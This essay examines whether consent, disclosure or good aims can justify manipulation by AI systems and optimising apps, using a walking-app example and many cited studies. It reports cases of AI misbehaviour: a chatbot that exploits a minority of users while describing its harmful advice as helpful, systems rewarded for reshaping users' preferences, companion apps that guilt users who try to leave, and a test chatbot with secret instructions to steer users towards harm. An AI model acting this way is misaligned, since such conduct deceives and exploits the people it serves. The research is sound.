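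In therapy and medical research, people can agree not to know something. Participants in drug trials routinely agree not to know whether they are getting the drug or a dummy pill. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used a similar approach, warning participants in advance that information in the study might be inaccurate and correcting the falsehoods before they left. A patient could likewise agree to exercises whose purpose the therapist will explain only later. The patient relies on the therapist's professional duty to put the patient's interests first, which a walking company doesn't have unless the law or a contract imposes it.

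### When people can't freely agree or leave

Consent has to be revocable, which is a problem for Ulysses contracts. If Clare can cancel the nagging the moment she finds it annoying, it won't do much, but if she can never cancel it, she has given a company control over her. A reasonable compromise is to delay when a cancellation takes effect. She could agree in the morning that she can't stop that night's messages, but remain free to cancel the next day's.

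EU data protection law requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. An optimising system may work against this rule, because many measures fall when a user leaves. Companion apps already use emotional appeals when people say goodbye, and they could plausibly learn to do the same when people try to withdraw consent. The company should therefore not let the system optimise the cancel button or the consent screen.

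Employees and gig workers often can't refuse. A driver who depends on a ride-hailing app for her rent will probably accept whatever messages it sends to keep her driving. She may understand the terms, but her agreement isn't voluntary if refusing means losing her income. Her consent would be more meaningful if drivers who refused got the same work on the same terms.

Children aren't competent to consent to much of this. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, cite research in which children treated robots as friends and told them secrets they wouldn't have shared with an adult. Parents can give permission for many things on a child's behalf, such as a toothbrushing game that cheers for a six-year-old. But their authority exists to protect the child, so they can't waive the child's claim not to be exploited by a toy.

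Berzuk and colleagues also argue that information may not be enough for adults. People respond to social signals instinctively, and someone who knows that a robot has no feelings may still be unable to resist becoming attached to it. Their example is the companion app Replika, which removed erotic conversation in 2023. Users were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for existing users.

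Many of the robot experiments were short or staged, and people respond more strongly to physical robots than to characters on a screen, so it isn't clear how far the argument applies to a phone app. The argument is most convincing for people who are already dependent. Someone who can't imagine an evening without her AI companion isn't in a good position to renew her consent to it, though she may have been in a good position to consent when she first installed the app.

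### Approval given afterwards

Suppose a woman who never agreed to the false hint finds out about it after a year. She is fitter, has come to love walking, and says she is glad the company lied to her. Her later approval may not make the lie acceptable.

Her later approval doesn't count as permission. If a neighbour takes someone's car without asking and the owner later says she doesn't mind, she has forgiven him, but he still had no right to take it. When the company sent the hint, it didn't know how she would feel about it, and it sent the same hint to people who feel differently.

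Her approval could still be evidence that the hint was good for her, but the app may have changed the preferences she now judges it by. Suppose that before the hint she rated an evening of reading 8 out of 10 and an evening walk 4, and now she rates reading 3 and walking 9. Swapping a book for a walk loses 4 points by her old ratings and gains 6 by her new ones.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues show that if designers wrongly assume that people's preferences stay fixed, training can reward a system for changing what people want. The system can then score well by making people easier to satisfy.

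"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of judging a system that affects preferences, and finds that each either allows influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious. If designers go by a person's original preferences, the system has to keep following them even after she has learned something that changed her mind. If they go by her final preferences, the system can score better by giving her preferences that are easier to meet. Designers could also allow only influence that she would prefer to no influence both before and after any change, but then the system might be able to do very little.

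The legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix argues that a person can approve of how a chatbot has changed her without noticing what she has lost. Legal Theory Blog's *Delacroix on Conversational AI and Receptivity to Emergent Salience* (2026) presents the argument of her paper *Below Belief*. She is concerned with people's ability to notice that something matters when nothing in their habits marks it as important. A chatbot that remembers its users tailors its answers to each user's profile, which may gradually narrow what that user can find significant. Her beliefs may stay the same, and she may be proud of who she has become. Delacroix still considers this a harm, because it damages the user's ability to notice what matters, even if it frustrates none of her aims.

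A woman who asks a chatbot what to do at the weekend might get better and better suggestions for walks but never learn that she would have loved pottery. She would have no reason to complain, and in a survey she would say she was very satisfied. The argument is plausible but hard to test because, according to Delacroix, the measures used in persuasion trials would not detect the loss. Old friends and favourite newspapers can also narrow people's interests, but they seldom adjust every suggestion to a record of what someone has liked before.

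Later approval should still carry some weight. Teachers and parents change what people want, and often the best evidence that they did it well is that the person is grateful as an adult. A man who has stopped gambling after treatment judges his old life by preferences that the treatment gave him, but most of us would still trust his judgement now over his judgement when he was losing his wages. His earlier preferences don't deserve more weight just because they came first.

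Approval counts for more when the person knows exactly what was done to her, has been away from the system for some time and can still take up the alternatives. A survey of approval can also mislead if it leaves out people who quit. Suppose 1,000 people receive the false hint and 400 delete the app. If the company surveys the other 600 and 480 say they are glad, it can report 80% approval, though only 48% of the people it lied to have said they approve. If the company then makes approval the measure, the system will start selecting messages that make people say they are glad.

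## Does telling people make it acceptable?

Putting up a notice is much easier than getting real permission, so a company might hope that it can steer people as it likes, provided that it tells them. People who know about an influence can discount it, argue with it or leave, but how far they can do so depends on what the company tells them.

### Five things a company can disclose

Suppose an insurer pays the walking company for every user who reaches 8,000 steps. The company could disclose five different things to a user who is about to receive the false hint about her friends.

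| What the company discloses | Example of a notice | What the user learns about the hint |
|---|---|---|
| That an AI is involved | "AI helps choose your messages." | Almost nothing |
| That it seeks to influence her | "Our messages are meant to get you walking." | Why she is getting it, but not whether it is true |
| Which measure it serves | "The system sends whatever gets most people to 8,000 steps." | That it won a contest, if she thinks about it |
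| Who gains | "An insurer pays us when you reach 8,000 steps." | That the company has a reason to exaggerate |
| Which tactic is in use now | "We made up the next message. We don't know what your friends think." | That it is false |

The first notice would be just as accurate above the health fact or the goal reminder, so it doesn't help her tell the hint apart from them. The next three give her more reason to be suspicious, but she would still have to work out for herself that rewarding a system for steps doesn't favour true messages over false ones.

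The last notice would stop the hint from working. Hardly anyone would go out to placate friends who haven't complained, and the share of people who walk would probably fall to about the 18% who walk without any message. A similar notice for the goal reminder, such as "We send this at six because you usually walk then", would do no harm. Nor would a notice change the effect of the hourly nagging much, since its purpose is already obvious.

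Naming the tactic isn't always enough. "This message uses social pressure" accurately describes the hint, but a user could take it to mean that her friends really are disappointed and the app is using their disappointment to influence her. If the message is a lie, the notice has to make that clear.

Susser describes a case in which Uber's drivers could see almost everything except the fact they needed, which was how much extra they would earn in a busy area. Uber used to show them the exact amounts on a map, with busy areas coloured from yellow to red. In October 2015 it removed the figures but kept the colours. Drivers presumably knew that Uber wanted them in the red areas, but they had formed their habits using the old map, which showed the extra pay there.

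If the system also chose the notice, it would choose a vague one such as "We personalise messages to keep you motivated", because more people would still walk after reading it. So the system should not optimise the notice or the consent screen. The company can test the notice by asking users if they think their friends are really disappointed.

### Does openness cure manipulation?

One argument for disclosure is that if manipulation is hidden influence, a company that tells people how it is influencing them is no longer manipulating them.

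Even on that definition, the argument works only if people know about the influence while it is happening. Susser argues that people stop noticing familiar tools and attend to whatever they are doing with them, and a notice from the day they installed the app won't change that. He calls for "absolute transparency" about such systems but also for a strict duty of care towards their users, which would be unnecessary if transparency were enough. The argument also shows only that open influence isn't manipulation. Such influence could still be wrong for another reason, as an open threat usually is.

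The larger problem is that some manipulation works even when it is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of teenagers who openly press a friend to smoke. Guilt trips and nagging are often just as open. Emotional blackmail depends on openness. A man who plans to sulk if his girlfriend goes out can pressure her with that plan only by letting her know about it. If the walking app had a cartoon coach who would "cry all evening" unless the user went out, explaining the tactic to the user would put much the same pressure on her.

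The political theorist Gregory Whitfield replies to such cases by arguing that manipulators don't have to hide their aims completely, as long as they could plausibly deny them. This covers a friend who sighs and says "no, you go, I'll be fine", but not the teenagers, who would happily admit what they wanted.

Alan Strudler's narrower description, from 2005, is more useful. He describes one sort of manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Disclosure cures this sort of manipulation by stopping it from working, so the walking company can't tell people about the hint and keep its 26%.

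So a company that discloses its methods has to give up its tricks but can keep applying most of its pressure. Influences such as defaults, timing and friendliness fall between the two, and may or may not work on people who know about them. Experiments can settle whether they do, but not whether it is right to use them.

### The publicity test

Another proposed test is whether a company *could* tell people what it is doing. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls required principles of justice to be ones that a society could acknowledge openly. Thaler and Sunstein adapted this idea in *Nudge* (2008), arguing that a government shouldn't adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. They think a government that breaks this rule risks embarrassment and also treats its citizens as tools. They recommend the rule to private organisations as well.

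An employer that enrols staff in a pension by default easily passes a test of openness, because it can announce and explain the policy without making it pointless. Thaler and Sunstein think subliminal advertising fails this test even when its aim is good, because people can't see it and so can't monitor it.

The test works well for catching practices that a company would be ashamed of. The walking company would have to announce, "We tell people that their friends are disappointed, because it gets three more in every hundred to walk than reminding them of their own goals," and most managers would not want to say that publicly.

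But if willingness to speak were all that mattered, a company that is proud of its tricks would pass. Its defence must also be one that the people it exploits could reasonably accept. Williams and colleagues' chatbot gave 98% of its simulated users good advice and exploited the other 2%. If the company behind such a chatbot put its policy to a vote, the 98% might not mind, but the company would still have to justify the policy to the 2%.

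It also matters how specific the announcement is. In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), the philosopher Luc Bovens considers a government that announces it will use subliminal messages but doesn't say where or when. People would know about the policy but couldn't recognise any instance of it. Bovens thinks a watchful person should be able to spot each nudge as it happens. By that standard, the walking company can't defend the hint by publishing a policy that "some messages may be fictional", because a user can't tell from her screen which messages are fictional.

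### Being able to disclose and disclosing

A company can pass the publicity test without disclosing anything. If it sends the goal reminder at six because more people walk then, it could easily explain this, and few users would feel cheated if it never did. A company can also disclose a practice it couldn't defend, for example by mentioning the false hints on page 40 of its terms.

A company can screen tactics before using them by asking whether it could tell people about them. This takes little effort, and it would have removed the false hint from the list before the first test. But if the company only asks itself the question, it is judging its own conduct, and it will be most lenient when a tactic is earning the most money. Actually telling people gives them information they can act on and lets outsiders check the company's claims.

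A company that uses a learning system may not know what it would have to defend. Nobody at the walking company chose the hint, for example. The test is useless in such cases unless someone first checks which messages are performing best.

### What two AI developers have published

Two developers of large language models have published standards for how their models may influence people. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells it not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also contains something close to a publicity test: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build products on Claude aren't supposed to be able to turn it against their users, for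 example by having it invent a deadline.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, the current version of which it announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of the spec's five values are relevant to manipulation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of, and facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

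The new Spec also has a passage on people who might change their minds if they thought longer, such as someone about to send an angry email (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out what the person has overlooked and help her reflect, but it may not treat its own prediction of what she would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz also reports that the Spec's "red-line principles" are unchanged, including the principle that OpenAI won't allow anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. Under an earlier version, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models were supposed to avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda.

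The two standards address different problems. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a user will be glad tomorrow if she walks tonight, and exaggerates the benefits to persuade her. Anthropic's test is whether the model would be comfortable telling her about the exaggeration. The passage in OpenAI's Spec rules out the excuse that she would have agreed in the end. Anthropic's test may not rule out nagging, because a model could be comfortable admitting that it nags, so the rule against exploiting weaknesses has to cover that case.

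A model's comfort with disclosing its influence is also an uncertain guide if its training has gone wrong. When Williams and colleagues had their chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always described its harmful advice as good for the user. A model like that might readily disclose what it was doing.

Both documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, but the models fall short. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. Even if a model behaved as intended, a company could ask it for 500 honest reminders and let a bandit algorithm choose among them. Every message might meet the developer's standards, but the model wouldn't control which ones the algorithm sends to whom, or how often.

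### Nudges that announce themselves

Critics of nudging used to argue that nudges work only in the dark. Several experiments have tested this by announcing them.

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues had people fill in an imaginary advance directive, a record of the care they would want if they were dying and couldn't speak. The form came with one answer already selected, either prolonging life or keeping the patient comfortable. The researchers told some people about this before they filled in the form. They told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The preselected answer still influenced people in both groups.

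Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, gave 728 people in a laboratory €10 each and asked how much of it they would donate to climate protection. For some, a suggested donation of €8 was already filled in. Some of these people were told that the figure might influence them, some were told its purpose, and some were told both. The suggested figure raised donations, and none of these notices reliably changed its effect.

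In a field experiment by Floor Kroese and colleagues (2016), two snack shops at a Dutch railway station moved healthier food next to the till. One also put up a sign explaining that this was to help customers make healthier choices. Both sold more of the healthier food. The experiment covered only a handful of shops over a short period, but it fits the other results.

These experiments show that some nudges don't depend on secrecy. But they all used mild nudges towards things many people approve of, and none involved a falsehood. We can't infer that people would respond the same way if they learned that someone had lied to them.

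Disclosing who gains can leave people worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when they didn't have to disclose this, and about $24 when they did. The guessers made some allowance for the disclosed bias but not enough, and their guesses were further from the truth than when the advisers disclosed nothing.

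The advisers may have exaggerated because they felt that a warning entitled them to, or because they expected people to discount what they said. An optimising system can't feel entitled to anything, but it could easily learn to exaggerate when people discount its messages. If users learn to ignore half of what the walking app's messages say, only the more extreme messages will still get them walking.

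### Labelling messages as AI-written

A label on an AI-written message discloses only the first of the five things. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested such labels in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. About 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing.

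The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no reliable difference to how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

This suggests that the EU's new duty to identify chatbots may not protect people from persuasion. But readers aren't obviously wrong to be persuaded by a message they know a machine wrote. A sound argument for paying athletes is sound whoever wrote it, so someone who finds it convincing has no particular reason to change her mind on learning that the author was a machine. The label would matter more if the message relied on its author's experience, as many of the bots' comments on r/ChangeMyView did. For example, "As a trauma counsellor, I disagree" gives readers no reason to reconsider their view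 if they know that no counsellor wrote it.

### Exposing tactics during a conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a much more detailed kind of disclosure in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They built a chat interface called DISARM that shows people, during a conversation, which manipulative tactics the chatbot is using and which hidden aim each may serve.

The analysis covered 488 people living in the United States. They first rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought various statements were. Each person then asked a chatbot for advice on a related topic and exchanged seven to ten messages with it. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to steer people towards something harmful. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

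About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants who clicked on the reply could see the suspicious phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, its aim and how it might be influencing them.

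| | Ordinary chat | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the harmful belief, out of 100 | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Average increase in confidence, out of 100 | 11.2 points | 10.7 points |
| Trust that the chatbot meant well, out of 7 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Rating of the advice as biased, out of 7 | 4.3 | 5.6 |

The disclosures reduced the shift in belief by 12 points, or 78%. This is a large effect, especially compared with the AI labels, which had no effect that Gallegos and colleagues could detect. The comparison isn't exact, because the label experiment used short policy messages and the disclosure experiment used a chatbot with a harmful aim. But the difference is consistent with the walking app example, which suggests that naming the tactic should have a far larger effect than mentioning the AI.

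People could be protected without openly resisting the chatbot. In about 40% of their messages they carried on with the conversation. They disputed the content of the advice in 28% of messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Those who carried on cooperatively most often also tended to move further towards the harmful belief, though they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

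The disclosures also seem to have changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than their plans. Their ratings of how ethical it was fell by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary), while their intention to act on its advice fell by 0.52. Some people apparently concluded that the chatbot was dishonest but still meant to follow some of its advice.

The experiment may overstate the interface's benefit for three reasons. The chatbot had instructions to back off when someone resisted, so part of the benefit may have come from that instruction. A real system that optimised a measure might try something else. Participants who had just read a warning about manipulation may have been reluctant to admit that they had changed their minds. And nobody used the interface with an honest chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether such warnings would make people reject good advice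 too. Smith and colleagues do report that general trust in AI fell in both groups, and that belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among those who saw the disclosures.

Outsiders can't yet reliably identify a chatbot's tactics, which is a bigger practical obstacle than any of these. DISARM could identify each tactic because the chatbot planned it before writing, and the interface read the plan. An outsider would have only the text. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, agreement between two of the researchers across 100 replies was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. Reliable disclosure of tactics therefore depends, for now, on the company that runs the system. The walking company can disclose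 its tactics more easily than most, because they are a list of messages that it can read.

### When people know and are moved anyway

If an influence still works after users are told about it, a company can't treat that as proof that they approve. The influence may have been harmless because users could have resisted it and didn't mind, but it's equally possible that knowing about an influence doesn't protect people from it.

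It helps to ask whether the disclosed fact gave people a reason to act differently. Readers who learn that an AI wrote a sound argument mostly have no such reason, so they make no mistake by remaining convinced. Disclosure failed for the people guessing at coins, because learning that their adviser earned more if they guessed high certainly gave them a reason to discount the advice, and they didn't discount it enough.

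The defaults are harder to interpret. Suppose 60 in 100 people who know about the preselected answer choose comfort care when it is the default, and 40 in 100 choose it when it isn't. Then at least 20 in 100 are giving an answer that depends on the form. They might have no strong preference and be happy to take the suggestion, which seems fine for a €10 donation. They might also find the question so unpleasant that they leave the form as it is, which is more worrying when the question is about how they will die. A researcher could ask them again a week later on a form with nothing selected. If most repeat their answer, they probably didn't mind the suggestion, although some may be sticking to what they said before.

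For systems that people use every day, an off switch is a better test. If the walking company explains its hourly nagging, offers an off switch and finds that most people leave the nagging on, that is some evidence that they want it. The evidence is weaker if the switch is hard to find or users are too worn down to look for it. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, many people who stayed to talk to the companion kept saying they wanted to leave, so their extra messages don't show that they approved, however well they understood what the companion was doing.

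Disclosure can also shift the blame to users, because a company that has put up a warning can say that anyone who was deceived had been told. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that warns people about a manipulative chatbot and so reassures them that it is safe to keep talking to it. They argue that resisting manipulation shouldn't be the user's job alone, and that a chatbot should drop its hidden aim when someone objects. A company that can label each manipulative reply as it goes out already knows enough to stop sending it. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, the obvious remedy was to remove the harmful instructions.

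## Can a good aim justify manipulation?

People who manipulate others for a good cause generally accept that manipulation is usually wrong, but argue that the good they do outweighs the wrong. How convincing this is depends partly on whose good they mean, so each aim needs its own defence. The walking company could say that it is helping users reach a goal they set themselves, that exercise is good for them whether they want it or not, or that unfit people push up everyone else's insurance premiums.

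### Helping someone keep a resolution

The clearest example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which Irving manipulates Tonya into staying away from the abusive partner she has decided to leave. Suppose he has already tried reminding her why she decided to leave, but it didn't work, and he now falsely tells her that her partner is living with someone else.

Irving has a good case. Tonya made the decision with a clear head, would probably regret abandoning it, and could be badly hurt if she went back.

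Massimo Renzo objects that Irving still imposes an end on Tonya, even if the end is only that she should achieve her own goal. Because she already wants that goal, the imposition is easier to see if she changes her mind. Suppose she thinks about it for months, talks to a counsellor and concludes that her partner really has changed. She could ignore an honest friend who argued with her, but Irving's lie would go on influencing her because she doesn't know it is a lie. That matters especially to someone escaping a controlling partner, who has had enough of other people managing her decisions.

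Renzo is right that Irving wrongs her, but the lie still seems justified if she is in serious danger tonight and nothing honest has worked, provided Irving tells her the truth once she is safe.

The walking company can't use this defence, even for users who chose the goal of 8,000 steps themselves. Its users are not in immediate danger, it has an honest reminder that works, and it knows much less about them than Irving knows about Tonya.

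*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* recommends guiding people by their own goals instead of changing those goals. This limit on aims is sensible, but it would allow the false hint for every user who wants to walk more, so a limit on means is necessary too.

### Choosing someone's good for her

*Paternalism* means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend a mild form of it in *Nudge*. They argue that somebody has to arrange people's options, and that people make predictable mistakes. They conclude that whoever arranges the options should make people more likely to end up better off, "as judged by themselves", while keeping it easy for them to choose something else.

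Pensions are the best-known example. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its savings plan unless they opted out. About 86% of them took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before the change. But many kept the preset contribution of 3% of their pay, including some who would probably have chosen to save more, so even a helpful default can leave some people worse off.

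This defence covers arrangements that people can easily refuse, but it doesn't cover the false hint, because a user can't reject the hint's influence until she knows it is false. Sunstein himself groups manipulation with lies and paternalistic coercion, arguing in *Evaluating Manipulation* that all three insult people's dignity and replace their choices with those of outsiders.

In *Judging Nudging*, Nys and Engelen (2017) argue that some nudges towards health are manipulative but still justified, for instance because they preserve people's autonomy. They add that even nudges that violate some people's autonomy can be the legitimate result of democratic decisions. A vote does give a government legitimacy that a company lacks, since citizens can debate the policy and elect someone who will end it. But a majority's approval isn't enough to justify manipulation that works mainly on a minority.

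Medicine has faced a similar question. Wilkinson recalls in *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?* that early medical ethicists asked whether doctors should hide from patients that they were about to die, or exaggerate a treatment's chances of success so that patients would agree to it. The modern answer is no, mainly out of respect for autonomy, even though such doctors often meant well and knew far more about medicine than their patients.

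Planners can also be wrong about what counts as a mistake. Wilkinson points out that health isn't always the most important value, even to the person whose health it is. A woman with two jobs who skips her walk to sleep may be choosing well. The encyclopedia cites Sarah Skwire's criticism of two economists who saw manipulation behind many ordinary purchases. She accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves.

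### Fighting manipulation with manipulation

Wilkinson's main argument, first made in a 2017 article, concerns people whom someone else is already manipulating. California's health department paid for an advertisement in which a glamorous young man lights a cigarette as a beautiful woman approaches. The cigarette wilts, she walks away, and a voice explains that smoking is a leading cause of impotence. The advertisement plays on men's fears and shows surprisingly young victims, but tobacco companies had spent years portraying smoking as manly and sexy.

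Such an advertisement might lead a smoker to notice that both sides are manipulating him and start to think for himself, which would make him freer. Or he might swap one set of manipulated beliefs for another and quit out of exaggerated fear. Wilkinson argues that even then he is healthier and has lost no autonomy, because the tobacco companies had already taken it.

As Wilkinson accepts, the second half of this argument assumes that nobody could have freed the smoker altogether, that the campaign's methods are no worse than the industry's, and that the smoker was not about to come to his senses on his own. The argument may also treat autonomy too much as if it were all or nothing, since a man manipulated by two parties could easily have less control over his life than a man manipulated by one.

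Wilkinson contrasts the anti-smoking advertisement with a campaign that uses mothers' guilt to promote breast screening. As far as he knows, nobody is manipulating women into avoiding screening, so that campaign has no opposing manipulation to counter. The walking app falls between the two. Some users may be at home because a video service has learned how to keep them watching, but the company doesn't know which ones. Inventing a reproach from a friend also seems a worse trick than starting a video automatically.

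### Protecting other people

Manipulating someone is usually easiest to defend when that person threatens others. If a drunk guest wants to drive home, the host may hide the guest's keys and pretend to help look for them. The guest can't fairly complain that the host is deciding what is good for him, since the host is mainly protecting others on the road. Marcia Baron regards manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in influencing others, and her examples of the opposite vice include failing to stop a guest from driving home drunk.

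Manipulating someone is harder to justify when they aren't the source of the danger. Suppose a blood bank with adequate stocks tells its donors that it will run out tonight. More people give blood, and a few patients may benefit. But the donors weren't threatening anyone, and the blood bank is exploiting their kindness. The lie would be easier to defend in a real emergency, but then the blood bank could tell donors the truth.

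Appeals to other people's interests are also easy to apply too broadly, because nearly everything a person does affects somebody else. A government could say, for example, that its critics endanger public order. The drunk driver could kill someone within the hour, but a missed walk might add only a fraction of a penny to a stranger's insurance premium, which is too little to justify lying.

### When some framing is unavoidable

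Defenders of nudging often say they aren't adding any influence. Something has to be at eye level in a canteen, so putting fruit there only replaces one influence with another of the same kind. The encyclopedia's example of the crowded train shows that this argument can't excuse everything.

In *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, Douglas imagines canteen staff spraying the air with a safe drug that gives customers a mild desire for vegetables. Most people would probably think this wrongs customers who haven't agreed to it. But brain chemistry always influences what people want to eat, so the spray, like placing fruit at eye level, replaces one influence with another of the same kind. If the defence excuses the fruit placement, it seems to excuse the spray too.

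One could object that the spray is deliberate, while the chemistry it replaces was mostly an accident. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch think this difference matters because someone who deliberately shapes another person's choice imposes her will on that person, even if the choice would have been just as irrational without her. But the fruit is also placed at eye level deliberately, so the same objection applies to it. Douglas concludes that people who defend nudges in this way must concede something significant, such as that the spray is acceptable.

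Some influence is unavoidable, but that excuses very little. The canteen manager still needs a reason for choosing this arrangement, and she has a good one, since fruit is healthy and anyone who wants cake can reach down for it. The walking company's goal reminder likewise has to arrive at some time, but the company doesn't have to find the minute when each user is least able to refuse. It could pick the time at random or let the user choose. A message also has to put some fact first, but it doesn't have to include anything false.

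### What a justification has to show

Whether the aim is the person's own goal, her welfare or someone else's safety, a justification for manipulation usually has to meet five conditions.

1. **A real benefit.** There is good evidence that the manipulation achieves something valuable, and not only a higher score on the measure.
2. **No less objectionable means.** Nothing more honest would do the job about as well.
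3. **Proportion.** The benefit is large enough to outweigh the wrong. Only the benefit beyond what the best honest method would achieve counts.
4. **A fair spread of costs.** The manipulation doesn't leave a few people to pay heavily for small gains to others.
5. **A right to set the aim.** The manipulator is entitled to pursue this aim for this person, perhaps because she chose it, because he holds a public office that carries the responsibility, or because someone is in immediate danger.

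| Condition | Irving's lie to Tonya | The false hint |
|---|---|---|
| A real benefit | Yes, if she is in danger | Probably, for some users |
| No less objectionable means | Met, because honest reminders failed | Not met, because the goal reminder achieves most of the effect |
| Proportion | Met if the danger is serious | Doubtful |
| A fair spread of costs | Met, since she bears the cost and gets the benefit | Not met, since most people who read the lie don't walk because of it |
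| A right to set the aim | Yes, because she set it | Only for users who chose the goal |

People skip the second condition most often. A manipulator can make almost any trick look good by comparing it with doing nothing.

### The sums for 40,000 walkers

If the rates in the walking company's test hold for all its users, the following numbers of people walk 8,000 steps in a day.

| Message | Walkers a day | Gain over no message |
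|---|---|---|
| None | 7,200 | |
| Health fact | 8,000 | 800 |
| Goal reminder | 9,200 | 2,000 |
| False hint | 10,400 | 3,200 |

The false hint gets 3,200 more people walking, but the company could get 2,000 more by sending the reminder instead, so only 1,200 are due to the manipulation. The company sends 40,000 falsehoods a day to get those 1,200 extra walkers, or about 33 for each.

The step count also leaves out any distress. Suppose the hint upsets 1% of users, or 400 people, so badly that they lie awake or stop answering their friends' calls, while the reminder upsets nobody. If a day like that is as bad for someone as five walks are good, the distress cancels out the benefit of 2,000 walks a day.

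| False hint compared with | Extra walks | Cost of distress, in walks | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 3,200 | 2,000 | +1,200 |
| Goal reminder | 1,200 | 2,000 | −800 |

So the hint does good compared with silence and harm compared with the honest reminder. More generally, if a share *p* of users are upset and each loses the equivalent of *d* walks, the hint does worse than the reminder whenever

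40,000 × *p* × *d* > 1,200, or *p* × *d* > 0.03.

The harm outweighs the benefit if 3% of users lose slightly more than the value of one walk, or if 0.3% lose slightly more than the value of ten. Nobody knows precisely how many walks a sleepless night is worth, but a company that looks only at steps treats *d* as zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

Manipulation can also be unfair even when its benefits outweigh its harms. If each upset user's distress counted as two lost walks, the total would be 800 lost walks, and the hint would still beat the reminder by 400. But 400 people would lose sleep so that others could get a little fitter, and they might be the same 400 every night.

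The company would need a large survey to find them. Suppose 3% of people who get the reminder and 4% of those who get the hint say they are seriously worried about a friendship. With 500 people in each group, that is 15 against 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 in each group, it is 300 against 400, which is almost certainly not due to chance.

Some harms appear only later or elsewhere. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* warns that behaviour can spill over from one setting to another. People nudged into behaving well in one setting sometimes behave worse in the next. For example, a user who walked to placate her friends might decide that she has earned a takeaway.

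Users may also discover the lie. Suppose they do so after 100 days and stop responding to any of the app's messages. By then the hint has produced 120,000 more walks than the reminder would have. But the reminder would have kept producing 2,000 extra walks a day, so the gain disappears in another 60 days.

### Do honest means work as well?

The walking app example assumes that the lie works best, but experiments on conspiracy theories offer evidence about whether good aims need dishonest means. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had believers discuss their theory with GPT-4, which had instructions to talk them out of it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

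However, the researchers had told participants that they would be talking to a neutral AI, so a sceptic could say that the experiment did some good through a small deception. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In the first experiment, 1,290 American believers rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

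| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Like the original | 10.9 points |
| The AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants think of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI has instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse. When the AI couldn't use evidence, it told more stories and talked more about the harm such beliefs do to other people, which moved believers much less. A good argument also worked without a conversation. In a second experiment, with the newer GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something else.

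Telling people the aim may still reduce the benefit. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so the drop from 10.9 to 9.1 could be chance or a real loss. But if a researcher can keep most of the benefit while telling people what the AI is for, she has little excuse for not telling them.

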